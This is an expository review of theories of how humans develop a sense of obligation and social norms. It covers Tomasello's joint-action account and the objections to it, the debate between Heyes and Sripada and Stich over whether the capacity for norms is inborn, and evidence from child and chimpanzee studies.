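A child who puts back a sticker that nobody will miss must have got the idea that she ought to from somewhere. Tomasello thinks it comes from working with other people. His 2020 article on obligation argues for this in what amounts to six premises:

1. Two people who need each other to reach a shared goal form a "we". They pursue the goal together, and together they keep each other to their parts.
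2. The activity has roles, and each role has standards that apply to whoever fills it.
3. Since the task needs both partners, either could take the other's role, and both answer to the same standards, each comes to see the other as equally deserving.
4. When one partner protests at a lapse, the other therefore accepts the protest as legitimate.
5. She learns to direct the same protest at herself, and feels it as pressure to do her part.
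6. After the age of three, her cultural group takes the partner's place, and she feels bound by norms even when there is nobody in particular to whom she owes it.

Suppose the bench that Lena and Tom are carrying is too heavy for either to lift alone. Lena feels one kind of pressure because the bench will fall if she lets go. An ape that has to climb a tree to get an apple is under the same kind of pressure. Lena would stop feeling it if she stopped caring about the bench. But she also feels that she owes it to Tom to keep hold, and the theory has to explain why. Tomasello's answer is that they took on the job together, so if Tom complains when she lets go, he speaks for the pair, which includes her. She can't dismiss the complaint as just his preference, because she would have made the same one if he had let go.

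Tomasello gives a parallel evolutionary account. At some point early humans had to find food together or starve, so a person nobody wanted as a partner died. Partners could abandon a poor collaborator, or they could complain and give her a chance to improve. People who cared about these complaints did better.

### What the theory adds to Hume and Darwall

David Hume had already connected obligation with cooperation. In his account, people leave one another's property alone on condition that others do the same, and they keep promises because society runs more smoothly if everyone does. They feel obliged because they also approve of these rules when they consider them from a general point of view. Tomasello objects that approval is the attitude of a spectator. Lena could approve of a rule against dropping benches and still feel no pressure to follow it when her favourite swing is free.

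Darwall's account explains the pressure as coming from other people's authoritative demands, but doesn't explain where second-personal competence comes from. Tomasello uses the first three premises to fill this gap. Lena minds Tom's blame because she depends on him and wants to remain someone he would work with. She recognises his authority to complain because they both took on the standard he is applying. On this view, toddlers develop this competence by building, carrying and playing with other people.

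### Sharing what two children earned together

If joint work creates such a bond, children should treat a partner more fairly than they treat other children. When three-year-olds can divide things as they like, they give away only about one item in four. In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) had pairs of three-year-olds work to obtain toys, and by apparent luck one child ended up with more. In one comparison, the toys ended up equally divided in 75 per cent of cases when the children had worked together, and in 25 per cent when they had worked side by side.

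That comparison has only 24 observations, but it repeated an earlier result from Hamann and colleagues. Children equalised in nine of 12 observations after collaborating and in three of 12 after working side by side. Tomasello therefore overstates the difference when he writes that children "almost never" equalise without collaboration.

Children who work together may simply become fonder of each other. Tomasello grants that extra sympathy could explain why they share more with a partner and resist leaving one, but he denies that it could explain why they stop once the shares are equal. If Lena has three toys and Tom has one, giving him one makes them equal, but a child who only wanted to please him might give two. The children who had more gave just enough to make the shares equal.

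Corbit and colleagues (2017) tested more directly whether children were being generous or wanted equality. According to Tomasello, children who had collaborated turned down splits that favoured either child and readily accepted only equal ones. Envy could explain turning down splits that favour one's partner, and generosity could explain turning down splits that favour oneself, but a child who turns down both seems to care about equality.

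Five-year-olds dislike getting less than others in their group, but Grocke and colleagues (2015) found that they are content with less if everyone has agreed beforehand on a fair procedure, such as rolling a die. Sympathy doesn't explain this well, because the contented child is the one who got less. Tomasello concludes that children want their partners to treat them as equals, whatever they end up with. He adds that sympathy wouldn't lead a child to protest that something is unfair, or to excuse herself when she leaves a game.

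These arguments count against sympathy alone, but not against an explanation that combines sympathy with a norm. The three-year-olds in Boston already said that they should share equally, although most of them didn't. Working together might make a child fond enough of her partner to act on a norm she had learned elsewhere. She would then share because she was fond of her partner and stop at half because of the norm.

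An experiment by Corbit (2019), which Corbit and Moore describe in a commentary published with Tomasello's article, counts against the mixed explanation. Children aged three to five shared with another child before and after doing something together. They shared more after reaching a concrete goal together, even when the things they shared had nothing to do with their joint work, so they weren't just dividing what they had earned. They did not share more after playing a social game, which should have made them like each other at least as much.

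The same result counts slightly against the first premise, because two children playing a game are also acting as a "we". Corbit and Moore suggest that a game can go well in many ways, so the players have less need to hold each other to their roles. If this is right, joint action has much effect on fairness only when each partner depends on the other doing their part.

### Whether the work or the assurance binds

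The philosophers from whom Tomasello borrowed the idea of a "we" doubt that it can explain the sense of obligation. In *Tomasello on “we” and the sense of obligation*, Bratman (2020) imagines a child and an adult who start playing with a ball without agreeing to anything. They are playing together, and the child can work out that she has to give the ball back if the game is to go on, but she need not think that she owes it to the adult. According to Bratman, the feeling of owing appears only once the partners have assured each other that they will play. In that case the assurances create the obligation, and people can give assurances without acting together, as when both are insincere.

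Philip Pettit, also a philosopher, turns this into a dilemma. If Tomasello means joint action in Bratman's sense, that doesn't explain why partners should begin to hold each other responsible. If he means it in Gilbert's sense, partners already have the idea of a joint commitment, and the theory assumes what it is meant to explain.

Tomasello replies that commitments come in degrees, so children and early humans could have moved gradually from Bratman's kind of joint action to Gilbert's. He cites an experiment by Siposova and colleagues (2018) in which a child and an adult were collecting small rewards when a large one appeared that they could get only by working together. The adult looked excitedly at the child and then at the large reward, but didn't propose anything. Children went after it, and if the adult then slacked off, the children quite often rebuked the adult in normative terms.

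Children evidently don't need a spoken agreement to hold a partner to a joint task. But an excited look can be an assurance, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of working together from the effect of an assurance. A scale from weak to strong commitments also doesn't explain why a child at the weak end feels wronged and not just disappointed. The sticker agreements made over video calls come closer to isolating the effect of an assurance, because they involved no shared task. They influenced only the five-year-olds, so by that age an assurance may be enough to create a sense of obligation, as Bratman would expect.

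### Partners who aren't equal

Darwall welcomes much of the theory but objects to the way it derives equality (premise 3). Partners owe each other respect as equals even if only one of them can fill both roles, or if one does most of the work. He concludes that cooperation presupposes equal standing and can't be its source. He similarly argues that agreements bind people only if there is already a requirement to keep them.

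Tomasello answers that he can't see what is left to explain beyond partners' understanding of how they should treat each other. He and Darwall are partly asking different questions. Darwall wants to know what makes it true that Lena owes Tom something, which a psychologist can leave open, while Tomasello wants to know how she comes to feel that she does.

Darwall's remark about unequal work has a psychological version, however. If children see partners as equally deserving because each contributes equally, they should depart from equal shares when one contributes more. Schäfer and colleagues (2015) found that children aged 4 to 11 in three societies considered who had produced more, but gave it different weight. This partly fits the premise, but it also means children who have worked together don't all draw the same conclusion about what each deserves.

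Walter Sinnott-Armstrong points to obligations between people who aren't equals, such as employees and bosses or children and parents. He suggests that some norms come from bargaining in which the stronger side gets the better deal. For example, most people think it much worse to kill a beggar than to let one starve. Perhaps this is because the rich, who strongly influence moral opinion, could be murdered too but are unlikely to need food. Sinnott-Armstrong isn't sure this explanation is right. Tomasello replies only that both parties to an unequal norm still have some obligation to uphold it, but Sinnott-Armstrong wanted him to explain that obligation.

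### Obligations without cooperation

Julia Marshall argues that some obligations come from relationships and don't require joint activity. She gives the example of a father with a sick baby, who may feel that he has to stay at home when he would rather go on holiday, although he and the baby aren't working towards anything together. She and her colleagues asked children aged 5 to 10 in the United States, India, Germany, Japan and Uganda about a child who was hungry or had been hurt at a park. At every age and in every country, children said the child's parent has to help.

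Tomasello replies that five-year-olds already understand the roles their culture assigns to people, including the role of parent. He predicts that two- and three-year-olds would not think parents have special obligations to their children. This is his most useful reply, because studies of children that young could show that he is wrong.

People also seem to feel obligations to complete strangers. David Dunning and colleagues gave adults $5, which they could keep or hand to someone they would never meet. If they handed it over, it became $20, and the stranger could keep it all or return $10. On average, participants put the chance of getting anything back at 40 to 50 per cent, which makes handing over the money worth $4 to $5, no more than they already had. Clear majorities still handed it over, and participants described trusting the stranger as something they should do more than something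 they wanted to do. (About 80 per cent of the strangers returned the money.)

Tomasello treats this as trust between members of the same cultural group. He can give the same reply about five-year-olds who defend a rule they invented alone. But because this cultural "we" includes people who have never met or done anything together, he can appeal to it in almost any situation, so cases like these can hardly count against the theory.

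### Bonds with parents

Several commentators think obligation begins before children have partners of their own age. Ross Thompson points to Kochanska's finding that children who had a cooperative, mutually responsive relationship with a parent later complied more when the parent was absent. Carpendale and Lewis argue that seeing someone as an equal doesn't explain why one feels obliged to them. In their view, the motive comes from affection between infants and their caregivers, which later develops into respect.

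Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, also start with infants. From two or three months, babies smile and coo at people and get upset if an adult stops responding. Moll and colleagues take this to mean that infants already relate to another person as a "you". They accept that infants don't apologise, feel guilty or demand explanations, so they claim only that Darwall's kind of competence starts here, not that babies have obligations.

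Tomasello replies that mothers of many other species care for their young just as devotedly, yet neither they nor their offspring come to understand obligation. He regards affection as one of a child's basic social motives, and obligation as "another voice" that evaluates those motives. The comparison with other mammals is good evidence that a bond with a parent isn't enough to produce a sense of obligation, but it doesn't show that the bond is unnecessary. Chimpanzees hunt together and, by his account, don't feel obliged to one another, so hunting together isn't enough either, unless it involves the kind of joint goal he thinks they lack. He concedes at the end of his reply that the theory needs to include parents, and perhaps friends.

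### From the partner to the group

Melanie Killen and Audun Dahl object to the claim that the group takes over from the partner (premise 6). If children felt obligations because they identified with a group, they would find it hard to condemn the group's actions and would feel few obligations to outsiders. Killen and Dahl cite research in which children distinguish welfare, rights and fairness from authority and group consensus by about age three, and judge it wrong to harm people outside their group. They add that young children constantly quarrel with siblings and friends over toys and turns, and they think children learn about obligation from these conflicts as well as from cooperation.

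Tomasello largely agrees about dissent. He says that people form a moral identity by deciding between conflicting demands, and that each person has to assent freely to her decisions. He had already described an experiment in which five-year-olds saw three other children treat a needy child callously, and many of the five-year-olds helped anyway. He interprets this as loyalty to their identity as moral members of their culture. Killen and Dahl would have predicted the same behaviour without mentioning culture, so the result doesn't favour either side.

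Tomasello accepts that some people come to include all of humanity in their "we", but a three-year-old can't think this way. Preschoolers do object to harm done by outsiders as well as by insiders. However, he notes that the victim in the relevant experiment belonged to the child's own group, so the children may have been protecting one of their own. A better test of the theory would be whether they object as strongly when someone from their own group harms an outsider.

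Marjorie Rhodes (2012) told three- and four-year-olds about two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children predicted that a flurp would harm a zaz rather than another flurp, but they didn't expect flurps to be any nicer to each other than to zazes. Tomasello takes this as evidence that children think members of a group have obligations to each other that they don't have to outsiders. But a child who predicts that a flurp will harm a zaz may still think it wrong.

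Rhodes doubts that children generalize from their own partnerships. When experimenters put children into made-up groups, the children are nicer to their own side but not especially mean to the other. They predict the reverse for flurps. She suggests that children apply a more general idea that members of a category are supposed to be a certain way, much as they think cheetahs are supposed to run fast.

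Tomasello finds it plausible that children learn about obligation both by taking part and by observing, but he proposes that at about three they develop a group-mindedness that covers both their own groups and other people's. This reply weakens the link between partner and group, because if an understanding of groups matures by itself at three, children may not be extending to the group something they first learned from a partner.

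Moll and colleagues question whether three-year-olds think of rules as belonging to a group. A girl whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato will assume that this is the right way to do it, rather than her culture's way, because she may not know that there are others. Preschoolers do enforce conventional norms mainly on members of their own group, which is evidence against this view. But experimenters tell children exactly who belongs to which group, and group boundaries are much harder to see outside the laboratory.

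### Different cultures, different pressures

Not everybody experiences obligation as "I don't want to, but I have to". The philosopher David Olbrich gives the example of a man who finds himself unable to betray his spouse. He doesn't feel forced to be faithful, and would feel the obligation as a demand only if he were reluctant. Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2018) found that adults from cultures with a Confucian heritage were more likely than those with a Western heritage to associate an obligation to help with pleasant feelings and a sense of acting freely. Canadians of European descent often made this association too.

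Tomasello accepts these points and leaves the relation between obligation and aspiration to future research. The points weaken his account only modestly, because a person can enjoy doing something that she would still feel obligated to do if she didn't enjoy it.

Andrea Bender describes a study of promises in Germany, China and Tonga that raises a further difficulty for the idea that obligation begins in acting together. A conditional promise has the form "If you do this for me, I'll do that for you". In Tonga, such a promise obliged the listener to help, while the speaker was less bound to deliver the reward. Mutual help is a central virtue there, and people seem to hear the promise as a request. So even in a simple exchange, what two partners owe each other depends partly on what their culture has taught them.

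Tomasello expects culture to matter mainly after the age of three, as children learn their group's norms. Young children's sharing does look similar across societies, and it diverges in middle childhood. He says cultural differences in moral behaviour before three would call his account into question. Hardly anyone has looked for such differences, partly because toddlers in many small communities are shy of adults, and he admits he can't call the account universal until someone looks.

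### The cost of surprising other people

Other theories explain the pressure by what it costs to let people down. Rotella, Sparks and Barclay propose that a person's willingness to help is

*h = k + i + d + s + e*

where *k* stands for kinship, *i* for her own stake in the other person's welfare, *d* for the demands of people who return favours, *s* for what helping signals about her, and *e* for other social expectations. Obligation is the part that depends on how people will respond, *d + s + e*. A woman who helps her brother move house might have given him an hour out of affection. If she stays all day because he helped her last year and the family would talk, the extra hours come from obligation.

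Tomasello replies that worrying about what "they" will think can't explain guilt or apology, in which a person accepts that the others are right. Rotella and colleagues think people feel guilt because it prompts them to repair relationships and limit the damage to their reputation. That could explain why guilt evolved, but it leaves out the person's belief that the blame is deserved, which is what Tomasello is trying to explain.

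In *The sense of should* (2021), Theriault, Young and Barrett try to explain the pressure without relying on either a "we" or a reputation. They start from the claims that the brain constantly predicts what will happen, that its errors use energy, and that it tries in advance to avoid using that energy. Other people are hard to predict, but less so if one does what they expect. If Lena keeps hold of the bench, she knows roughly what Tom will do next. If she lets go, he may shout, cry or run after her. She therefore benefits from learning what he expects and conforming to it. Not conforming would take more energy, and she feels that anticipated demand as a sense that she should conform.

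This account explains well why people feel pressure to follow pointless customs that nobody enforces. It explains behavior in the trust game less well, because a stranger the participant will never meet can't make her life less predictable. Perhaps the habit of meeting expectations carries over to such cases.

Surprise also doesn't explain why children in the bead game judged a puppet that announced its departure more harshly than one that asked permission, since both puppets gave about the same amount of warning. But this finding is about how children judge others, and Theriault and colleagues are mainly explaining the pressure people feel themselves.

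The theories differ most clearly about a boy who always takes the biggest share. Nobody is surprised when he does it again, so on the prediction account he should feel little pressure to stop. On Tomasello's account he should feel guilty, provided he still thinks of the others as his partners. Researchers could test this by repeating the toy-sharing experiment and telling the child with more toys that her partner doesn't expect to get any more. If she still evens out the toys after the two have worked together, her partner's expectations can't be her reason.

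### Which premises the evidence supports

There is good evidence that working together changes how three-year-olds treat each other (premise 1), but it doesn't settle how much of the change comes from the assurances that partners give. Children also treat the standards for a role as applying to anyone who fills it (premise 2). Tomasello quotes children who told a partner that "one must pull on the rope". But children say much the same about daxing, which a child can play alone, so they may not have learned to think this way from having partners.

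Equal sharing supports part of the claim that partners see each other as equally deserving (premise 3), but it doesn't show that they do so because they could swap roles. An experimenter could test this by giving some pairs a task in which either child can do either job, and others a task in which only one child is strong enough for the harder job.

The theory depends most on premise 4, that a child accepts her partner's protest as legitimate, but this premise has the least direct support. Tomasello says offenders typically give way because they think the protest is warranted, but he cites no experiment that measured this. Most of the studies record who protests, and many use a puppet as the offender. In the sorting game played in eight societies, the offenders were real children, and few of them gave way to an objector, though they weren't the objector's partners.

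Three-year-olds try to repair damage they have caused, which fits the idea that children turn such protests on themselves (premise 5). Fear of blame, or guilt learned from their parents, would explain these efforts equally well.

Premise 6, that obligation to a group grows out of obligation to a partner, is still a conjecture, and so is the evolutionary account behind it. Children become more attentive to groups between three and five. But the best evidence that they feel bound to a partner also begins at about three, when they already protest if someone breaks a rule they never agreed on with anyone, and even 18-month-olds correct people who depart from the way a simple game is played. To show that one kind of obligation grows out of the other, researchers would have to follow the same children from the age of one or two and test whether those who hold themselves to a partner's standards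 earliest are also the first to hold themselves to a group's.

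## Whether the capacity for norms is inborn, learned or shared with other animals

Chimpanzees hunt together, so if children learn about obligation from working with partners, they must start with something that chimpanzees lack. Tomasello thinks it is a readiness to form a "we". Other theorists think children are born with a capacity specifically for norms. Cecilia Heyes thinks they are born with little more than a stronger ability to learn from other people, who then teach them what a norm is.

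All of them accept that children learn the customs of the place where they grow up, such as whether to take off their shoes indoors. They disagree about whether children also have to learn how to think about norms.

### Two inborn mechanisms

The philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) set out what is probably the best-known theory of an inborn capacity for norms in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*. They propose two mechanisms. The first acquires norms by detecting signs that one is in force and inferring what it requires. The second stores the norms, detects violations, and makes the person want to comply and to punish violators.

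Suppose a girl starts at a nursery where everybody takes off their shoes at the door, and she sees a teacher stop a boy in muddy boots. The first mechanism lets her infer the rule that shoes come off indoors. The second makes her want to take hers off, and makes her cross with the next child who doesn't. The first mechanism works automatically, so she can't choose not to learn the norm. Sripada and Stich suggest that this mechanism may gradually switch off after adolescence.

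They leave open which signs the first mechanism responds to. Punishment can't be the only one, because children acquire some norms without ever seeing anybody break them. They also leave open how people store norms. A person might store a general rule, or she might store clear cases, such as stealing from a church collection plate, and compare new cases with them.

Sripada and Stich offer four kinds of evidence, which Heyes groups as universality, importance, early development and motivation. Every known society has norms, and their content varies within recurring themes. Nearly all societies restrict violence, for example, but the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of fighting spirit. Norms also matter for survival and reproduction because they regulate food, sex and status. Children distinguish norms from other social rules between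 the ages of three and five, and without being taught to, they get angry at people who hit babies.

The evidence about motivation comes mainly from economic games. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 units to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each member, so the group received 1.6 units but the investor got back only 0.4. If everyone invested everything, each player ended up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 units. If one player kept everything while the others invested all their units, that player got 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others got 24 each.

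In one version of the experiment, players could pay 1 unit after each round to take 3 units from another player. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round and kept the players anonymous, so a punisher could not benefit from any improvement in the offender's behaviour. Even so, 84.3 per cent of the players punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more. Sripada and Stich conclude that people want to punish violations as an end in itself.

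### What Heyes puts in their place

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes accepts most of these facts but denies that they show an inborn capacity for norms. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation could have arrived at similar solutions using general intelligence. Reading is also important in many societies, but people invented it too recently to have evolved a mechanism for it. A capacity that appears at age three may still be learned if children have had enough opportunity by then.

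Heyes also thinks that ordinary learning can make people want to follow a norm for its own sake. She gives the example of a Victorian child who has to stand up whenever an adult comes in. At first the child stands because adults smile at her for it. After many repetitions, standing up on these occasions comes to feel pleasant in itself, and she no longer needs the smiles.

Her doubts about punishment are partly empirical. Studies outside the laboratory suggest that people seldom pay to punish on someone else's behalf when nobody is watching, whereas in an economic game the experimenter is always watching. Mice and hamsters will also work for a chance to fight, so a taste for aggression doesn't require norms. A simpler problem with using the game as evidence of an inborn motive is that its players were adults, who had had many years to acquire it.

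Heyes's own theory has two levels. Young children first comply with norms and enforce them through general learning processes that other animals share, the same processes she uses to explain children's protests against puppets. These processes don't involve representing anything as required or forbidden. Explicit thought about norms develops later, when children begin to represent what other people expect of them. They build it from their general abilities to reason and understand minds, mainly through conversation.

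Heyes calls a culturally inherited way of thinking a "cognitive gadget" and uses literacy as her model. In her view, genes contribute only a starter kit of better memory, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards.

She cites suggestive evidence that explicit thought about norms depends on culture. From the age of three, Chinese children favour people they have seen helping others, while German children do so from the age of five. Children whose parents use more words such as "must" and "should" also use more of them. The second finding is weak support because parents also pass on their genes, and children may influence how their parents talk.

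Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, ask how normative language began. A person can say "I do not like your behaviour" without having any idea of a norm, but "Your behaviour is inappropriate" appeals to something beyond the speaker's own feelings. Children today can learn the second way of speaking from adults, but the first people to speak this way had no one to learn it from. Monsó and Moore argue that Heyes therefore needs to explain how those people came to do it without assuming that they already understood norms. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, grants that her theory needs a much fuller account of how language helps children develop normative thought, but doubts that it needs a matching account of how language evolved.

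### Could a child have learned it?

Heyes proposes to settle the dispute by looking at what children have the opportunity to learn. She adapts Noam Chomsky's argument about language, which holds that if children know more grammar than they could have worked out from the speech they hear, they must have inherited some of it. By the same reasoning, if a child's surroundings contain too little information to explain a capacity for norms ("poverty"), that is evidence that the capacity is inborn, while enough information ("wealth") suggests that the child learned it.

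The capacity is more likely to be inborn if children distinguish a norm from a habit before they have had a chance to learn the difference, or if they do so at the same age however much adults talk about rules. Evidence that their understanding develops earlier or later depending on what they see and hear would support Heyes's view that the capacity is learned. Researchers could compare twins who grow up in different homes, communities that explain rules a lot or hardly at all, and different species.

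Children can learn norms without explicit teaching, because adults reveal their attitudes through casual remarks and angry looks. A child who has seen adults lose their temper with wrongdoers has had a good deal of informal instruction, which weakens the claim that children punish without being taught to.

But having enough information available doesn't show that a child used it, or did so without special help. Sripada and Stich's mechanism also infers norms from observed behavior, so they too expect children in different places to learn different norms, perhaps at different ages. Evidence against their view would have to show that experience affects the capacity itself. Heyes suggests an experiment that might show this, in which adults reward children for copying people the children would not normally copy, such as someone who handles objects carelessly. Children should learn this easily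 if they rely on general learning processes, but with difficulty if they have a mechanism built to pick up the group's norms.

A defender of inborn mechanisms can reply that a capacity that began as learned would have become increasingly inborn. If thinking about norms was useful for long enough, people whose genes made it easier to learn would have had more children, and over many generations the capacity would have needed less and less teaching. Heyes answers that if children could already learn it easily and reliably from others, such genes would have brought little advantage. She also points to research on fear, where evolution seems to have changed what people attend to but not how they learn. People notice snakes more readily than flowers, which is probably inherited, but once they notice a snake, they learn to fear it by the same process as they would a flower, and they unlearn the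 fear at the same rate.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks useful learning always becomes instinct, but it is only an analogy, and norms may have evolved differently from fear. The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a middle position. He thinks people inherit a practical skill for getting things right, which evolved as a way of passing on toolmaking and which they later applied to how they treat one another. Heyes finds the comparison with craft compelling but thinks people acquire the normative part from their culture.

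### Norms in the first year

The younger children are when they respond to norms, the less time they have had to learn about them. In *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed 11-month-olds short animated stories. In one, a character knocked two balls together and a second character did the same, which pleased the first. A third character then either copied them or threw the balls in the air. The first two then either welcomed the third with happy faces or turned away angrily.

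The infants' pupils widened more, a sign of surprise, when the pair rejected a character that had copied them or welcomed one that had not. The infants seem to have expected the pair to approve of conformity. Köster and Hepach had also predicted that the infants would look longer at the surprising endings, but they did not. In a control version, objects moved by themselves in a consistent or inconsistent way before the characters reacted, and the infants' pupils showed no such pattern. This helps rule out the possibility that the infants simply linked consistency with happy faces, although fewer infants completed the control, and they saw only one example of each kind.

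Köster and Hepach take the result as a sign of an early, implicit understanding of norms, but they acknowledge that infants may only have learned how groups tend to react. An infant could expect a frown without thinking that the character deserves it. The result is also weak evidence for an inborn capacity, because 11-month-olds have seen many smiles and frowns, and each story had already shown one character welcoming another that copied it.

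Even younger infants may punish. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) let eight-month-olds affect events on a screen with their gaze. When an infant fixed her gaze on a character, a stone fell and crushed it. In five experiments with 120 infants, they came to look more at characters that had behaved antisocially. If they did so in order to crush the offender, they were punishing as bystanders long before anyone could have explained punishment to them. That would be closer to the evidence Sripada and Stich need than anything in the pupil study. However, the experiments concern harm, which infants might simply dislike, and do not test whether infants enforce arbitrary rules. After the failed replication of infants' preference for helpful characters, it would also be sensible to wait until other laboratories have repeated the result.

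### Picking up the norms of a new place

People often adopt the habits of their new neighbours when they move. Researchers followed Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania as they moved between camps and found that how much a person contributed to a common pool depended on what her current campmates gave, not on what she had given before.

Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, tested whether children adapt in a similar way. They showed 99 children from the Boston area, aged nine to eleven, a slideshow about an invented "Neighborhood X". Half saw people doing things such as cleaning up graffiti, and half saw people spraying it. The children then estimated how many people there would do things such as recycle, drop litter or keep a library book for ever, and decided how much to give to a child from the neighbourhood,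 who had no say in the amount.

The two groups formed very different views of Neighborhood X, even about kinds of behaviour the slides had not shown. These views predicted how much children gave there, although nobody in the slides had given anything away. The effect did not spread to other situations. When the researchers later asked for help with a task of their own, children's views of their real neighbourhoods best predicted how much they helped.

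This is roughly what a mechanism for acquiring local norms should do, since the children drew broad conclusions from a few pictures and applied them only where they were relevant. But nine-year-olds have had years of practice at fitting in, so Heyes can explain the result just as well. The children also may not have been following a norm at all. They estimated what people in the neighbourhood do, not what they ought to do, and a child may give less to someone from a littered street because she thinks that person deserves less.

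Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, studied norms from children's everyday lives. In two villages in the Republic of the Congo, BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. The BaYaka think anyone who has something is obliged to share it, whereas Bandongo families treat what they have as their own and usually barter or sell it to other families. Separate norms govern sharing between the two peoples. For example, a BaYaka man who hunts for a Bandongo family gets the animal's head, tail and guts, plus a gift agreed in advance.

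Children mostly begin to take part in exchanges between the two groups in early adolescence. Lew-Levy and colleagues therefore expected children to match adults' choices in a sharing game later with a partner from the other group than with one from their own. They tested participants from age five to adulthood and found that children acquired the norms for sharing both within and between groups in middle childhood.

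The finding counts against a simple version of the learning theory, in which children acquire a norm only once they start to practise it, but not against Heyes, because younger children go along with their parents to watch these exchanges and attend village meetings where people argue about the exchanges. In interviews with 66 adults, the Bandongo mostly said they had learned to share through instruction, while the BaYaka mostly said they had learned by watching and imitating. If these memories are accurate, children can acquire sharing norms without much direct teaching. But BaYaka adults also denounce selfishness in public speeches and mock it in satirical performances, so BaYaka children hear plenty of talk about norms even if nobody addresses it to them.

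### Chimpanzees as partners

The remaining evidence is from comparisons with other species. If the capacity for norms comes from general learning processes, other animals should have at least its simpler parts.

Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*, reviews experiments that gave chimpanzees and children similar tasks. When chimpanzees could get the same food alone or with a partner, they had no preference, whereas children overwhelmingly chose to work together. Chimpanzees stopped working once they had their own reward, but children carried on until their partner had hers. If a joint task was risky, a chimpanzee set off towards the food and hoped its partner would follow, without first making sure that it would. Chimpanzees did not get especially upset when a partner stopped cooperating.

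Chimpanzees also differed from children in how they shared. Unlike three-year-olds, a chimpanzee that ended up with most of the food after working with a partner did not equalize the shares. In another experiment, chimpanzees shared no more with a partner who had worked than with one who had done nothing. Some well-known studies suggested that capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees object to unequal rewards. But according to Tomasello, six laboratories failed to repeat the result with capuchins under stricter controls, and three studies from another laboratory failed to repeat it with chimpanzees.

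These experiments make it likely that chimpanzees treat partners mainly as a means of getting food. The results are less informative about norms in general, because the experiments test for the kind of norms that human partners have. Not everyone accepts Tomasello's view of chimpanzee cooperation, either. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) notes that Christophe Boesch interprets the group hunts of chimpanzees in the Taï Forest as the pursuit of a joint goal.

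### Bystanders to theft and infanticide

An animal that attacks a thief may just be angry at losing its food. Researchers have therefore tested whether bystanders, who have lost nothing, also punish thieves. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Riedl, Jensen and colleagues let chimpanzees punish a thief by making its food tray collapse. The chimpanzees punished those who stole from them but never those who stole from others, even when the victim was a close relative, according to National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged*. Fear of the thief doesn't explain this, because some bystanders were dominant over it (*The emergence of human prosociality*).

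High-ranking chimpanzees sometimes break up fights between others. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) reports that they do so rarely, but more often when a group is unstable, and suggests that they are concerned for the community. But an animal can want a fight to stop without thinking that either side has done wrong.

Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees’ Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, tested how chimpanzees react to something worse than theft. They showed chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking and killing an infant. Other films showed chimpanzees cracking nuts, chimpanzees hunting a monkey, or adult chimpanzees threatening and fighting one another. The viewers watched the infanticide about four times as long as any other film, according to The New Daily (2015). Screaming doesn't explain the difference, because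 other films also contained it.

The chimpanzees evidently found infanticide remarkable, but only one became visibly agitated. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, thinks they were probably just curious. Long looks are ambiguous, like the infants' wide pupils, because an animal may stare at something because it is rare. But films of strangers are a weak substitute for a real attack. Monsó and Moore mention reports that chimpanzees scream when they see others being aggressive towards infants, even unrelated ones, which looks more like protest.

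### How much depends on the definition

Andrews and colleagues propose identifying norms in animals by behaviour first and investigating the causes afterwards. They object to the usual approach, which is to ask whether an animal has the psychology that produces norms in humans, because researchers don't agree on what that psychology is and so can't say whether an animal has it.

One definition of a normative regularity is a pattern of conformity that members of a community maintain socially. They can do this through punishment, but also through friendliness, tolerance and teaching. The definition excludes drinking a lot of water on a hot day, which everyone does without social pressure. It includes some human behaviour that involves hardly any thought about rules. For example, on a crowded escalator where everyone walks, a person who stands still gets bumped from behind and soon starts walking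 too.

The definition also seems to include Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat those that don't keep up. Andrews and colleagues accept this because many different psychological processes may lie behind human norms, and they would rather start with too many cases than exclude some by definition. They then compare cases along six dimensions, such as how an animal represents a rule, why it conforms and who punishes violations, and crickets score very low.

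Even under this broad definition, not every animal tradition is a norm. In one experiment, groups of vervet monkeys learned to prefer either blue or pink corn, and monkeys that moved to a group with the other preference switched to it, although both colours were available. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that this shows conformity but not social maintenance, because we don't know what happens to a monkey that keeps eating the colour its group avoids. They describe the evidence for norms in animals as only suggestive so far.

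Monsó and Moore challenge Heyes on the same point. They argue that many simple animals may qualify if early compliance and enforcement count as normative, but that none can if only explicit thought about rules counts, because animals lack language. Heyes chooses the first option. She requires both compliance and enforcement, so fruit flies that merely copy one another's choice of mates would not count, although the crickets apparently would.

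The table applies three standards to some of these cases. One case involves cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish. A male cleaner chases away a female that eats the client's mucus instead.

| | Others maintain the pattern | Uninvolved individuals enforce it | Signs that the enforcer has a standard in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mormon crickets eat those that stop marching | Yes | No, the eaters get a meal | None |
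| Vervet monkeys adopt the local corn | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Male cleaner fish chase females that eat mucus | Yes | Perhaps, but the male may lose the client too | None |
| Chimpanzees punish those who steal their food | Yes | No | None |
| Three-year-olds correct Max's daxing | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Heyes disputes it |

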